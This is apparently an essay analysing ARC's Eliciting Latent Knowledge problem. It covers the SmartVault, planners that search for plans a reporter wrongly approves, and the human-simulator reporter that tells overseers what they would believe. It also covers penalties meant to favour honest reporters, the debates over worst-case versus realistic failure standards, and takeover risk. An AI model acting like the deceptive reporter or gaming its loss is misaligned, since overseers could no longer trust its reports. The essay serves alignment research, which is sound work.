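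Another reason is that effort makes the most difference when success is neither very likely nor very unlikely. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of avoiding catastrophe follows a logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If p is that chance, a small amount of extra progress raises it in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent. The same work therefore raises the chance about 25 times as much at 50 per cent as at 1 or 99 per cent.

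Yudkowsky uses the same curve in his second essay. Coral estimates the odds against a badly run project at 1,000,000 to 1, and says good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1, which is still hopeless. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15 per cent chance of success to about 47 per cent. So researchers who think catastrophe fairly unlikely should work on scenarios worse than they expect, and those who think it very likely should work on better ones. A researcher with this motive can agree that a scenario is unlikely and still defend working on it, because that is where the work would matter. A commenter added that the calculation changes if everybody else is already working on the same scenarios.

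Finally, many unlikely failures can add up. Shlegeris does not expect a terrorist to join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison the data, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of escaping all of them would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A scenario can therefore be worth preventing even if it probably won't happen. Shlegeris also mentions, as a more general reason for pessimism, that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans.

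He then applies these distinctions to training. A misaligned AI will look for any gap in its developers' defences, so closing only some of the gaps achieves little. Gradient descent does not search for ways to defeat the developers. If a few of the models it could produce would deceive them, the risk depends on how common those models are, because a model that training never produces cannot interfere with anything.

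### Two selections in the SmartVault

An ELK scheme like ARC's SmartVault involves two selection steps. Gradient descent selects a reporter. A planner then searches for actions that the reporter approves, and the vault carries out the plan that scores best. This can be dangerous even if the planner isn't trying to steal the diamond, because a search for approved plans will tend to find any that the reporter wrongly approves.

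Suppose that training has produced a reporter which wrongly approves one plan in 100,000. In each of these cases the diamond is gone, the predictor's computation contains that fact, and the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. Developers who checked the reporter on 1,000 random plans would find no mistake about 99 times out of 100. The planner now tries a million plans. About ten of them will fool the reporter, and the chance that none will is

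(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00005

The planner might not choose one of the ten bad plans. Suppose another 1,000 approved plans really do protect the diamond. If the planner picks at random among the approved plans, it picks a bad one about 1 per cent of the time. But if it runs the plan with the best score, and a faked picture scores slightly higher than a real rescue, it will almost always pick a bad one.

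Even if only one plan in a million fools the reporter, a planner that tries a million plans has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one that does. Getting this chance below 1 per cent requires a reporter that fails on fewer than about one plan in 100 million. If the planner tries a billion plans, the failure rate must be a thousand times lower still. These calculations treat plans as independent random draws. A planner that improved its plans step by step towards higher scores might find the reporter's mistakes sooner.

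Rare failures in training behave differently. Let π be the probability that training produces a flawed reporter, q the proportion of plans that fool the flawed reporter, and n the number of plans the planner tries. If the alternative is a reporter with no flaws, the probability that the planner finds a bad plan is

π × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

As n grows, the term in brackets approaches 1, so a small q no longer protects the diamond. The probability π stays the same however many plans the planner tries. A failure rate of one in 100,000 plans makes disaster nearly certain, because the planner tries so many. If the rate is instead one in 100,000 training runs, developers who train one reporter have a one in 100,000 chance of getting a flawed one.

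Developers could lose this protection by accident. If they trained thousands of reporters and kept the one whose approved plans looked best to humans, they would select for reporters that approve convincing fakes.

The security argument thus supports the part of the strict standard that concerns plans. ARC wants a model that never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another, and "never" is reasonable when a planner searches for exceptions. The breaker can also reasonably use elaborate tampering plans that almost no random process would generate. One feature in ARC's contest is a plan for undetectable tampering that has nothing humanly recognisable in common with any plan for detectable tampering, and whose early steps are useless for the detectable kind. Developers who trained a reporter to recognise the attacks they could see might learn nothing about this one, but a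 sufficiently thorough planner might still find it.

The argument gives much less support to rejecting a strategy because some conceivable predictor would defeat it. Training does not search for such a predictor. Gradient descent does select for accurate prediction, so an alien way of representing the world could become likely if it predicts better than a humanlike one. But that is a reason to estimate how likely such predictors are, and critics of ARC would use that estimate to bound the probability of failure. ARC has to rely on the cryptographer's wish for generality to justify counting every possible predictor, however unlikely.

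Developers could also make the planner less dangerous. The LessWrong post *where does adversarial pressure come from* grants that a planner that searches all possible plans seems unnatural, and considers one that generates only plans similar to past ones. If such a planner tried 1,000 plans, and the reporter failed on them at the same rate of one in 100,000, the chance of meeting a bad plan would fall to about 1 per cent. But the vault might then lack an unusual plan when it needed one to stop an unusual thief. Yudkowsky favours changing the design on principle. He argues in the MIRI dialogue that developers should never run a search that would hurt them if it found something, and should not rely on clever defences to ensure that it finds nothing. The SmartVault's planner runs such a search unless the reporter is reliable.

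### You get what you train for

The breaker has a better reason to worry about some bad reporters than others. The Alignment Research Center's contest rules describe a general strategy of suggesting cases where "you get what you train for". If the builder proposes training with a loss function L, the breaker should consider a model that chooses its outputs to minimise L.

In the baseline strategy, for example, the loss rewards agreement with the human labels, so the model to consider is the human simulator, which copies even the humans' mistakes. If humans mislabel 50 questions out of 10,000, the direct translator disagrees with those 50 labels and has a higher loss than the simulator. With perfect labels, both have the same loss, and the heuristic shows only that the simulator is among the best solutions.

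This pressure requires no adversary. It is optimisation in Coral's sense, since training selects for low loss and can reach strange solutions that achieve it. It also distinguishes the human simulator from an arbitrary bad reporter. A reporter that answers "banana" to every question in 2022 gets no reward for doing so, whereas the simulator scores well because of the same feature that makes it dishonest.

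A builder who cannot show that regularisation would rule out such a model can still win by showing that the strategy works even if the model is deliberately working out how to minimise the loss. ARC suspects that better data alone cannot achieve this, and that the loss must include a term that depends on the model's internal structure as well as its answers. If a method based only on answers did succeed, ARC thinks it would most plausibly do so by making the loss computationally hard to game, for instance by using the AI itself to check answers for consistency.

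ARC recommends that builders ignore cases where the original predictor has learned something more complicated than inference, such as an optimisation process of its own, because ELK already seems hard without them. Builders have to consider learned optimisation only if their own training scheme encourages it. ARC's standard case therefore includes the planner's search and the pressure towards low loss, but does not need a predictor that schemes against its developers.

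### Is machine learning like computer security?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023) that security is a poor guide to training AI because machine learning is a strange domain of its own, and intuitions from other fields will mislead people about it. Swapping neighbouring layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, does little harm, but swapping steps in a cryptographic protocol usually ruins it. Researchers can train a network for one task, record how its weights change, and add that change to another copy to give it the same skill. They can also double a network's size without adjusting anything else and it will usually still work, whereas a rocket with a fuel tank twice the size would explode.

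These examples show that networks tolerate many changes that weren't chosen to break them. Coral's one-kilobyte system also tolerates random inputs, but she worries about something searching for the bad ones. Pope's evidence therefore does little to reassure someone worried about the planner. It may bear on how often training goes wrong, because a process that works under so many variations is less likely to depend on getting every detail right.

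Pope also argues that training is not an adversary. A security method that blocks 99 per cent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers will adapt to it. But he considers an alignment method that produces an AI with good values 99 per cent of the time close to a complete solution, because gradient descent will not change its inductive biases to make the method less effective. He grants that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but points out that an AI that does not yet exist cannot sabotage the research meant to prevent it.

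Pope's figure refers to training runs, so it corresponds to π = 0.01 in the formula above. On that reading he is right, and his argument is essentially the one Shlegeris makes about gradient descent. The argument does not extend to a reporter that judges 99 per cent of plans correctly, because a planner that tried a million plans would find about 10,000 that fooled the reporter.

He also suggests raising 99 per cent to nearly 100 by training several models and having them check one another. If ten models each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being bad, all ten would be bad with probability 10⁻²⁰. But Coral's objection to the seven keys applies here. If the loss favours human simulators, it will do so in every run, and all ten models will report that the diamond is safe. Pope proposes searching for inputs on which the models disagree, which would help only if some of them were honest.

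Pope doubts that a well-aligned system has to withstand every possible attack, since he believes that enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any person behave badly. He thinks the important question is whether a system moves towards or away from the inputs that would corrupt it, and people generally avoid being tortured. He argued that the ChatGPT of 2023 likewise did not steer ordinary conversations towards its own weaknesses, although hostile users did. The SmartVault's planner, by contrast, is a separate search that maximises the score, so it moves towards whatever inputs the reporter judges wrongly, and a reporter that only answers questions cannot steer it away. Pope would build an agent that cares about the diamond, while ARC aims to make the reporter's answers reliable.

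He also questions whether training for an objective gives a model that objective. Language models predict text, but he sees no sign that they want to. Similarly, water minimises its gravitational potential energy, but lakes do not dig themselves deeper to reduce it further. If Pope is right, the breaker needs a special argument for any case where the model deliberately schemes to minimise its loss. The human simulator, however, only has to compute a function that fits the labels, which doesn't require wanting anything. Whether trained systems exploit flaws in their rewards in practice, known as reward hacking, is a separate empirical question.

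Pope's last complaint is that alignment researchers, unlike security researchers, usually cannot tell when they have broken something. He gives the example of "optimization demons", self-reinforcing patterns that might exploit an imperfect training process and take it over. One person constructed a case with only 16 dimensions in which gradient descent produced such a pattern. About two and a half years later, another person repeated it with 1,000 dimensions and got very different results, which weakly suggested that more dimensions make the pattern less likely. People still disagreed about what either result meant for real networks.

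A commenter on *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI* wanted a stricter rule, under which a claimed failure doesn't count until someone demonstrates it in a product or at least a toy program. That rule would exclude any ELK counterexample that exists only on paper. Pope's complaint applies less to ARC's counterexamples than to the demons, because ARC requires the wrong answer to be unambiguous within the test case. People can still disagree about whether a real network would resemble the test case.

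In the comments on Pope's essay, a reader argued that security thinking is needed because an AI can think about its developers' methods, and that anyone with an alignment proposal should ask what happens when it does. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an adversary, but insisted that the laws governing training are not. He thought that the real research question is how to build an AI that does not game its specifications, and that researchers had made enormous progress on it, mostly by using large pretrained models, which generalise more sensibly from limited examples. The reader accepted that training is not an adversary, but argued that developers still need security mindset to choose the loss function and data well. Gradient descent searches for a program that does well on whatever they choose, and the reader believed that most choices would produce a misaligned AI. The remaining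 disagreement was about how often training goes wrong.

The post *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* tries to restore the security argument without treating gradient descent as an enemy. It starts from the point that an adversary can exploit an assumption only if the assumption is already false. Suppose developers wrongly assume that training cannot teach a model some undesirable policy. They would then prefer the model to be a weaker learner, since a stronger one is more likely to discover the policy. According to the post, this conflict between the developers' safety and the model's ability makes the situation adversarial.

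The test works well on ARC's second-round strategy, in which a human operator tries to fool the human who labels the answers. The strategy assumes that a reporter cannot pass training by simulating a human who uses everything people know. A strong model might manage that simulation even if a weak one could not, so the developers have a reason to fear a better learner. But this shows only what would happen if the assumption were false. Anyone who rejects the strategy on realistic grounds still needs evidence that a trained reporter would learn the simulation.

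## The case for counting only predictors that training would produce

A network that nobody trains cannot run a vault or report that a stolen diamond is safe, so if an ELK proposal fails only on such networks, the failure hurts no one. Under the realistic standard, researchers should therefore judge a proposal by how likely it is to fail on the models that training produces.

### Failure as a probability

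In the notation introduced earlier, F(S, w) is 1 if strategy S fails in world w and 0 if it doesn't, and D is the probability distribution over the worlds that training produces. The chance that S fails is

risk(S) = Σ D(w) × F(S, w)

where the sum runs over all worlds. A world that training never produces has D(w) = 0 and adds nothing, however badly S fails there. Critics who say that only plausible failures should count are using a rough version of this sum. They drop the worlds that look negligible and check S on the rest.

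The sum distinguishes between proposals that get the same verdict in ARC's game. Suppose strategy A fails only if the predictor does exact inference in a Bayes net, which happens in one training run in a million, while strategy B fails whenever the human labels contain mistakes, which happens in 30 runs out of 100. A breaker can refute each with one counterexample. But B is 300,000 times as likely to fail, which would matter to a developer who has to train something this year.

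Nobody can measure D, so the realistic standard depends on guesses about what is plausible. A defender of ARC might object to this, but ARC's game relies on such guesses too. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, illustrated this in the comments on Christiano's methodology essay with a story that a breaker could tell against any training method. Developers train a model but fail to consider some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in that one, which then arises. Shah did not claim that such stories were probable, but he couldn't see what in Christiano's rules excluded them.

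Christiano replied that a story has to explain why this rule of thumb, in this circumstance, leads the AI to kill people. He keeps adding detail until he finds a contradiction or becomes convinced that someone could fill in the rest. He agreed that this takes discretion, since he can check only so many details before accepting a story as plausible. He also tries to defeat a story by describing a different model that does better on the training data, or that training would learn more readily, which is already an argument about D. Shah liked the method and doubted only his own ability to apply it.

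### What the strict standard costs

One of ARC's rejected strategies compares a reporter's answers across situations. Two action sequences might look almost identical, with tampering obvious on one video and invisible on the other. A human simulator reports tampering only where humans can see it, so a person who compared the answers might become suspicious. Training could penalise such patterns. A bad reporter can't predict which other situations the humans will compare, so it might have to consider an enormous number of them. Answering honestly might then take less computation than any other way of looking consistent.

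The breaker replies that a bad reporter can learn to look consistent too. The computation this takes depends mostly on how humans check the answers, while a direct translator needs more computation as the predictor grows, so beyond some size the bad reporter needs less. Christiano and colleagues describe this argument as "very far from watertight" and think that some consistency check may well give honesty a large computational advantage. They still don't count the strategy as a worst-case solution. A researcher who used the realistic standard would ask what that size is and whether anyone will build a predictor that big.

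Some rejected strategies still fail under the realistic standard. ARC finds it plausible at first sight that the baseline would work, because translating the predictor's own understanding may be the most natural way to answer questions. But the training data cannot distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, the AI may choose between them "for inscrutable AI reasons, or just flip a coin". A fair coin would mean a 50 per cent chance of a dishonest reporter, which no sensible developer would accept. A builder who wants to use the baseline therefore needs evidence that training favours the translator, and cannot rely on not knowing which one training would produce.

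Critics also argue that studying unlikely counterexamples takes researchers' time away from likelier ones. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that labelling mistakes will lead training to produce a human simulator, and a 0.1 per cent chance that training will produce a predictor whose concepts no human could follow. Halving the risk from labelling mistakes removes 5 percentage points of risk, while eliminating the risk from alien concepts removes 0.1, a fiftieth as much. If each project takes a year, the year is better spent on labelling mistakes.

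This calculation assumes that each problem needs its own solution. ARC hopes for a single method that handles both, in which case the year spent on alien concepts would also fix the labels. The argument's strength depends on whether a worst-case method exists, and Christiano put the chance of that at about 50 per cent. If none exists, ARC's work would still produce the defeated strategies and a list of things to measure, but a critic could reasonably say that a more direct approach would have produced them sooner.

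Collin Burns, who tries to extract knowledge from real language models, has said in an interview that much theoretical alignment work is hard to verify and in some ways too focused on the worst case. A harsher critic on the forum LessWrong likened ARC's report to yak shaving, a programmers' term for an endless series of small tasks that delay the real one. The critic complained that the long discussion of Bayes nets missed the main danger, that a sufficiently smart AI could get round any constraint. This complaint gives the realistic standard little support, because someone with that fear should want a harder test than ARC's.

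ARC concedes that ELK is narrow and leaves aside the complexity of human values, the nature of agency and the theory of rational decision, all of which other alignment theorists study. ARC defends this by arguing that people can't easily say what they want from a solution to those problems until a concrete situation calls for one.

### Concepts that many learners might share

ARC gave up on another strategy, imitative generalisation, because of ontology mismatch. The strategy searches for the change to the humans' Bayes net that would let them, with AI help, best predict the videos. The humans then adopt the improved net, operate the vault with it and label what happened. ARC would like the search to add knowledge of, say, transistors while keeping the nodes for "diamond" and "robber". But in the worst case the best net has neither node, and people who adopted it could predict the videos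 without being able to say whether the diamond was still there.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has proposed a hypothesis that would make this case unlikely. He thinks that the structure of the world favours certain high-level concepts, which he calls natural abstractions, and that very different learners will converge on them. Roughly, an abstraction of this kind is a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and discards the rest. Let x be the detailed state of an object, s(x) the summary, and y something far away. Then s(x) is a good summary if

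P(y | x) ≈ P(y | s(x))

For the diamond, x might be the position of every atom and y the image on a camera across the room. Someone who knows only the diamond's position and orientation can predict the image almost as well as someone who knows the position of every atom. A predictor with limited computation can therefore benefit from representing the diamond as one object, as people do.

If Wentworth is right, D gives little weight to worlds in which the predictor has nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so critics can discount counterexamples that depend on such worlds. A test case on paper could easily hide how unlikely these worlds are, because the breaker draws the predictor's net by hand and nothing pushes it towards concepts that a learner would find useful. A practical method might depend on learners' tendency to form such concepts.

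Shared concepts would not rule out the human simulator. Suppose the predictor has about a million internal features and one of them tracks the diamond. Pointing to that feature takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Beliefs may be as natural an abstraction as diamonds, so a predictor that models people may also have a feature for what they believe about the diamond. Pointing to that feature would also take about 20 bits, and a single labelling mistake would be enough to favour the dishonest reporter. A preference for simple reporters would favour honesty if a reporter could learn human beliefs only by simulating human inference in full, because the simulator would then need a far longer description.

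### Turner's argument against robust grading

Worst-case demands seem best justified for the planner, because it searches for plans that the reporter wrongly approves. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks developers should not build a system that has to meet such demands. He argues in *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences* (2022) that an AI can pursue a goal reliably even if its values are imperfect, as long as nothing in the system searches for their flaws.

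Turner imagines a mother whose son misbehaves at school and who can choose what the boy will care about. She could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work (evaluation-child) or about working hard (value-child). Evaluation-child looks for the plan that his mother would rate highest, so her judgement has to be right about every plan he can think of. If she likes the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans that involve him more highly, the boy will exploit this as he gets cleverer. Value-child has no reason to look for her mistakes, since fooling her doesn't get any work done.

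Turner thinks of a value as a collection of many small influences on decisions. A person who likes candy might grab it on sight, plan to get some when hungry, and salivate on hearing the word. The person would still like candy if a few of these influences were missing, or if one of them started at a slightly lower level of hunger. The influences also don't have to work in every situation. Turner describes a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he enters a particular holiday home. If he knows this about himself and starts somewhere else, he will stay away from the house.

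An AI that values diamonds could avoid its own weak points in a similar way. It might mistakenly give some plan an enormously high rating if it thought the plan through in detail. But an agent that can reflect on its own thinking would predict that dwelling on such a plan leads to few real diamonds, so it would spend its time on better ways to make them. Turner concludes that "the answer is to not need a robust grader".

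Turner also criticises idealisation in a way that applies to ARC. Alignment theorists often try to make the problem of building a diamond-maximising AI easier by assuming an agent that examines all possible plans and never reflects on its own thinking. Turner suspects that this makes the problem unsolvable, because real agents use reflection to avoid fooling themselves. ARC found it strange that a method could work on realistic predictors but fail on simple ones, and Turner describes one way this could happen.

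In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), Turner argues that robust grading may be harder than alignment itself. He is 95 per cent confident that any grading rule for a real-world task has inputs that fool it. He notes that researchers cannot write a safe rule even for a modest task such as copying a strawberry, and infers that the difficulty comes from grading and has little to do with the goal's complexity. People acquired human values without any such rule. He would rather researchers tell what Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, calls a training story, which describes the model they want and explains why training would produce it instead of others. A training story is a claim about what training would produce, so a critic can attack it only by giving reasons to expect a different model.

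Turner's argument has a gap when applied to ELK, because he recommends an AI that cares about the diamond, while ELK is about getting truthful answers from a model whatever it cares about. Developers who aren't sure they have produced value-child would still want to ask the model questions. Value-child can also make mistakes. A reader suggested that the boy might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen and claimed only that the boy wouldn't go looking for such errors. If Turner is right, the errors stay about as rare as they would be without a search. But developers still need training to produce value-child, and if it produces evaluation-child in one run out of a hundred, the risk is the same as if it produced a flawed reporter that often.

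### Safe enough for now

The two hopes that Christiano and colleagues attribute to optimists are different beliefs about D. People who expect ELK to be easy believe that human simulators are rare whatever the size of the model, and that the ontology mismatch in ARC's test cases will never really come up. If training on easy questions is not enough, they expect another tool to work, such as mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a network's internal computations.

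People who would rely on weaker AIs until a lasting solution exists need to believe only that developers can get reliable work out of models up to some level of ability. A method that fails on a superintelligent predictor can still be good enough for this plan, because nobody has to use it on one.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, defends a limited aim of this sort in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*. He used to picture success as building AI that people would gladly give almost unlimited power, but he now considers this "the wrong standard to focus on". He gives more weight to goals such as preventing misaligned AI from taking over.

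Shah compares using AI for alignment research to hiring staff. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, a thread of his comments, he says he wants the most competent people he can get, including people more competent than he is, and treats the risks as something to mitigate. He accepts that the risks are more severe with AI. Elsewhere he comments on a safety plan that lists some measures as absolutely required, such as making sure that the first AI to speed up alignment research much isn't successfully scheming. He broadly likes the plan but says it has "an unwarranted amount of doom mentality".

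One hiring risk Shah mentions is an employee whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. A human simulator would pose the same risk, since its answers match whatever the evaluator would believe. The plan to rely on weaker AIs therefore works only if people can judge the research those AIs produce, and alignment research may be harder to check than a predicted video.

ARC and these optimists agree that someone must eventually deal with the problem. ARC's example of a situation neither side would accept is an AI-run factory in Tanzania so complicated that people cannot tell whether it is making tiny drones to kill everyone. The two sides disagree about whether a method that is reliable only on likely models can safely help people reach a better method.

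### Whose probability?

D depends on choices developers have not yet made, including the architecture, the data, the size of the model and how they attach the reporter. We can apply a failure rate for today's language models to a model a hundred times larger only if we have reason to think the rate stays the same. The realistic standard also refers to gradient descent, while ARC looks for approaches that would also work with other ways of searching for a model. Someone who calls a predictor implausible should therefore specify the training conditions they are assuming.

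People who agree about the conditions can still disagree about D. Some hope that gradient descent, as an imperfect search, will miss a dishonest policy even if that policy would score best. In Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra answers that this hope requires knowing a particular way gradient descent reliably falls short. She would want researchers to guess such shortfalls correctly "a lot of times" before she felt better. A breaker could ask for the same track record from anyone who dismisses a counterexample as unrealistic.

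Without such a record, doubt about the theory can swamp the risk that the theory predicts. Suppose a team has a theory of training which implies that the reporter will be dishonest in one run out of 10,000. The team is 99 per cent sure of the theory, and if the theory is wrong, the chance of a dishonest reporter is 50 per cent. The total risk is

0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005

or about 1 in 200, which is some fifty times the predicted rate. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the team has misjudged which worlds are realistic.

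### How rare is rare enough?

A risk that looks small for one training run grows as developers repeat it. If each run has an independent 1 per cent chance of producing a bad reporter, the chance of at least one in 50 runs is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 39 per cent. After 69 runs it reaches 50 per cent. Developers retrain their models often and several companies do so at once, so 50 runs is a modest number. To keep the total risk over 50 runs below 1 per cent, they would need a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000 per run.

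If checks before release caught nine bad reporters out of ten, the risk per run would fall to 0.1 per cent and the risk over 50 runs to about 5 per cent. But a human simulator gives the right answer wherever humans can tell which answer is right, so it is the kind of bad reporter that checks are most likely to miss.

The runs may not be independent, either, because developers tend to use similar architectures, data and methods. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a method shared by all 50 runs is flawed, the chance of getting any bad reporters stays at 1 per cent, but a flaw produces 50 of them at once. The average is half a bad reporter per 50 runs, the same as if each run had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing. Independent failures make at least one bad reporter much more likely, but developers can compare it with the good ones, which is impossible if every run fails together.

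How much risk is acceptable depends on how bad a failure would be. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where it is important to avoid the worst failures. In a low-stakes setting, a developer who finds a bad reporter can discard it and train another, so one bad run in a hundred may be only a nuisance. ARC is concerned with high-stakes settings. It claims that every counterexample to an ELK proposal can be traced to a situation in which a powerful AI deliberately and irreversibly takes control from humanity. If a failure would be 100,000 times as bad as a success would be good, the expected benefit outweighs the expected harm only when the failure rate is below about 1 in 100,000.

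For high-stakes settings, Ziegler and colleagues propose adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. This could make a given reporter wrong about fewer plans. But it would reduce the share of training runs that end in a dishonest reporter only if people could recognise and correct the dishonest answers.

Developers who saw no failures would need about 15,000 independent training runs to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 5,000, and they would need a trustworthy way to recognise a bad reporter in each run. Nobody can train the largest models that many times. Developers could train small models instead, but they would then have to argue that large models fail no more often. For systems that could do irreversible harm, the realistic standard therefore has to rest mostly on arguments about what training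 can produce. A developer who wants a risk below 1 in 5,000 cannot ignore a predictor just because it seems unlikely.

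## The charge that the strict test cannot be passed

A method that works on all predictors would be very useful if developers cannot safely ignore the unlikely ones. Some critics doubt that such a method could exist. The breaker may make the predictor as large and as alien as a counterexample requires, and the builder's proposal must handle every earlier counterexample as well as each new one.

### Four penalties and what defeats them

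ARC suspects that better training data cannot separate the direct translator from the human simulator, so many of its strategies add a regulariser, which is a penalty that depends on how the reporter works:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

λ sets the strength of the penalty. With perfect labels, the two reporters have the same loss on the answers, so training should produce whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder looks for a penalty that is always larger for the simulator, and the breaker looks for a world in which the simulator's penalty is smaller.

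The simplest candidate penalises the reporter's complexity, meaning the amount of information needed to write it down. The simulator must contain a whole model of how humans understand the world and a procedure for drawing inferences from it, while the translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept inside the predictor. A builder can increase the translator's advantage by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as where the diamond is, because the translator then needs rules for only a few concepts and the simulator still needs the whole model.

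The breaker responds by enlarging the predictor. The human model stays the same length, but the translator's rules may get longer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that represents the world in low-level physics and a reporter that must count the people in a room. If the predictor represents molecules, the rules must connect molecules to people, and if it represents atoms, or the fields that make up atoms, the rules must cross more layers.

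Their Game of Life appendix makes this more precise. The predictor reasons about individual cells on the grid, while humans see only how many cells are alive in each large block. Humans know objects by their behaviour. For example, one kind has 5 live cells and moves diagonally, and another has 13 and moves faster along a row or column. To report that an object is present, the translator must store the object's exact pattern of cells, but the simulator needs only the rules for how such objects behave. A pattern covering a million cells could take up to a million bits, while the rules would grow much more slowly with the object's size. For large enough objects, the translator could therefore be longer than the simulator.

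ARC admits that the physics example is unrealistic and could not grow forever, because "the physical world only has finite complexity". ARC keeps the counterexample because other differences in concepts might also make translation longer. It also thinks translating the inner workings of existing networks may already be complicated.

The penalty on computation fails in a similar way, because the translator's work grows with the predictor while the simulator's may stay fixed. The builder's best hope is to find training questions that are too hard for the simulator to answer from the video but easy for someone who knows what happened. Working out a message from its encrypted form is an extreme example of a hard question, but it might be too hard for the translator as well, and then it would not help to tell the two apart.

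Another penalty depends on how late in the predictor's computation the reporter gets its information. Suppose the predictor models a robbery in 100 steps. The robber puts a false picture in front of the camera at step 40 and takes the diamond at step 50, and the picture tears at step 90. The translator can report the theft using information from step 50, but the simulator needs information from step 90 to predict whether humans will notice. If the penalty counts all the computation needed to produce what the reporter reads, the translator gets the smaller penalty. The penalty must also count the reporter's own computation, or the reporter could avoid it by reading only the earliest inputs and repeating the predictor's calculations itself.

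The breaker responds with a reporter that stops as soon as it finds any argument that settles the question. Suppose a more skilful robber tampers with the camera at step 20, leaves no clue that humans could ever find, and decides at step 50 whether to steal the diamond. At step 20, humans are already certain to believe the diamond is safe, though the robber has not yet decided whether to steal it. An honest reporter must wait until step 50 to answer. A dishonest reporter that says "safe" once it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that humans will think so can answer at step 20. If this ever saves time on the training examples, the penalty can favour the dishonest reporter.

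The remaining penalty, on reporters that work with many different predictors, fails against the self-checking simulator when the predictor has a short description. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator can make one random check before each answer instead of checking the whole predictor. It would then answer inconsistently whenever the predictor differed from the one it expected.

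Each of these penalties fails under different conditions, so a builder might combine them. The breaker must then find a world that defeats the combination. Size helps the breaker in most of these cases, and a numerical example shows how much.

### What happens as the predictor grows

Suppose the human simulator always uses a billion operations to answer a question, whatever the size of the predictor. The direct translator uses 0.01 operations for each node in the predictor. If the predictor has n nodes, the costs are

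human simulator: 10⁹

direct translator: 0.01 × n

The translator and the simulator use the same number of operations when n is 100 billion. At 10 billion nodes the translator uses 100 million operations, a tenth as many as the simulator, so a penalty on computation favours the honest translator. At 10 trillion nodes it uses 100 billion operations, a hundred times as many as the simulator, so the same penalty favours the simulator.

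The builder could look for harder training questions that force the simulator to use a trillion operations. Training would then favor the translator for predictors of up to 100 trillion nodes, but the breaker would describe a predictor with a quadrillion. In this example, a builder who knows the predictor's size in advance can choose hard enough questions, if such questions exist. But the strict standard requires one strategy that works for every size. As long as the translator's computation grows with the predictor and the simulator's does not, any such strategy will fail once the predictor is large enough.

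So the speed penalty cannot pass the test in a world like this, though that doesn't make ELK impossible there. Suppose the predictor uses ten operations per node. At 10 trillion nodes, it uses 100 trillion operations to make a prediction, and the translator adds only a thousandth of that. Developers could easily run the honest reporter, but they could not get it by rewarding speed.

A reader of ARC's report argued that if the correct translation can take an arbitrarily large amount of computation, ELK must be intractable. Christiano replied that the translator's computation might grow without limit and still be a small fraction of the predictor's, perhaps 0.1 per cent. He also gave a reason to expect this. ARC says that a predictor knows a fact only if it uses the fact to predict better, so there is some hope that a reporter of such facts need not be more complex than the predictor, apart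 from an extra amount that depends only on the humans' model.

Another reader similarly worried that every proposal would break ARC's rule about compute. If the simulator is simpler and faster than the translator, any penalty that works must push training towards a reporter that needs more compute. A participant answered that the rule mainly protects the predictor. If training the reporter takes 10 per cent as much compute as training the predictor, doubling the reporter's compute raises the figure to 20 per cent. Forcing the predictor to use human concepts could do far more damage, because it might then predict much worse.

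ARC's concession that the world has finite complexity therefore saves the speed penalty only if predictors cannot grow to the size at which the costs cross. In the example, the costs cross at 10¹¹ nodes, so if the laws of physics limited predictors to 10³⁰ nodes, the penalty would still fail on every predictor with more than 10¹¹.

### Nine features at once

For its 2022 contest, the Alignment Research Center listed the nine conditions that had defeated earlier strategies. "Humans" here means people with as much help from AI assistants as the budget allows.

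| Feature of the world | What it defeats |
|---|---|
| Instructions for translating the predictor's concepts into human ones can be arbitrarily complex | Penalties on the reporter's complexity |
| The humans' Bayes net is simpler than the predictor's, by an arbitrarily large gap | Penalties on the reporter's complexity |
| The predictor's net is arbitrarily large, and single human concepts depend on a constant fraction of it | Penalties on computation |
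| The human simulator can cheaply infer well enough to match the translator, which may cost arbitrarily more | Penalties on computation, even with questions humans think are hard |
| The predictor may know what humans will believe before it knows the truth | Penalties on using late variables |
| The predictor's net, though very large, has a description simpler than the humans' net, by an arbitrarily large gap | Penalties on working with many predictors |
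| The predictor foresees some tampering that looks innocent to humans | Human inspection |
| After tampering, there may be no action that reveals it | Later experiments |
| Some undetectable tampering has nothing recognisable in common with the detectable kind | Learning from visible attempts |

Five of the nine features contain the word "arbitrarily", so a builder cannot satisfy them by making a constant larger. In one of the five, however, ARC assumes only that a human questioner cannot think of questions that force the simulator into hard inference. It does not rule out that the person designing the training method could find a trick for generating such questions.

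The list also grew as people made proposals. ARC gave four earlier proposals retroactive prizes of $1,000 to $5,000 and added the relevant counterexamples to the list. During the contest, it reserved the right to post new counterexamples, which later entrants would also have to answer.

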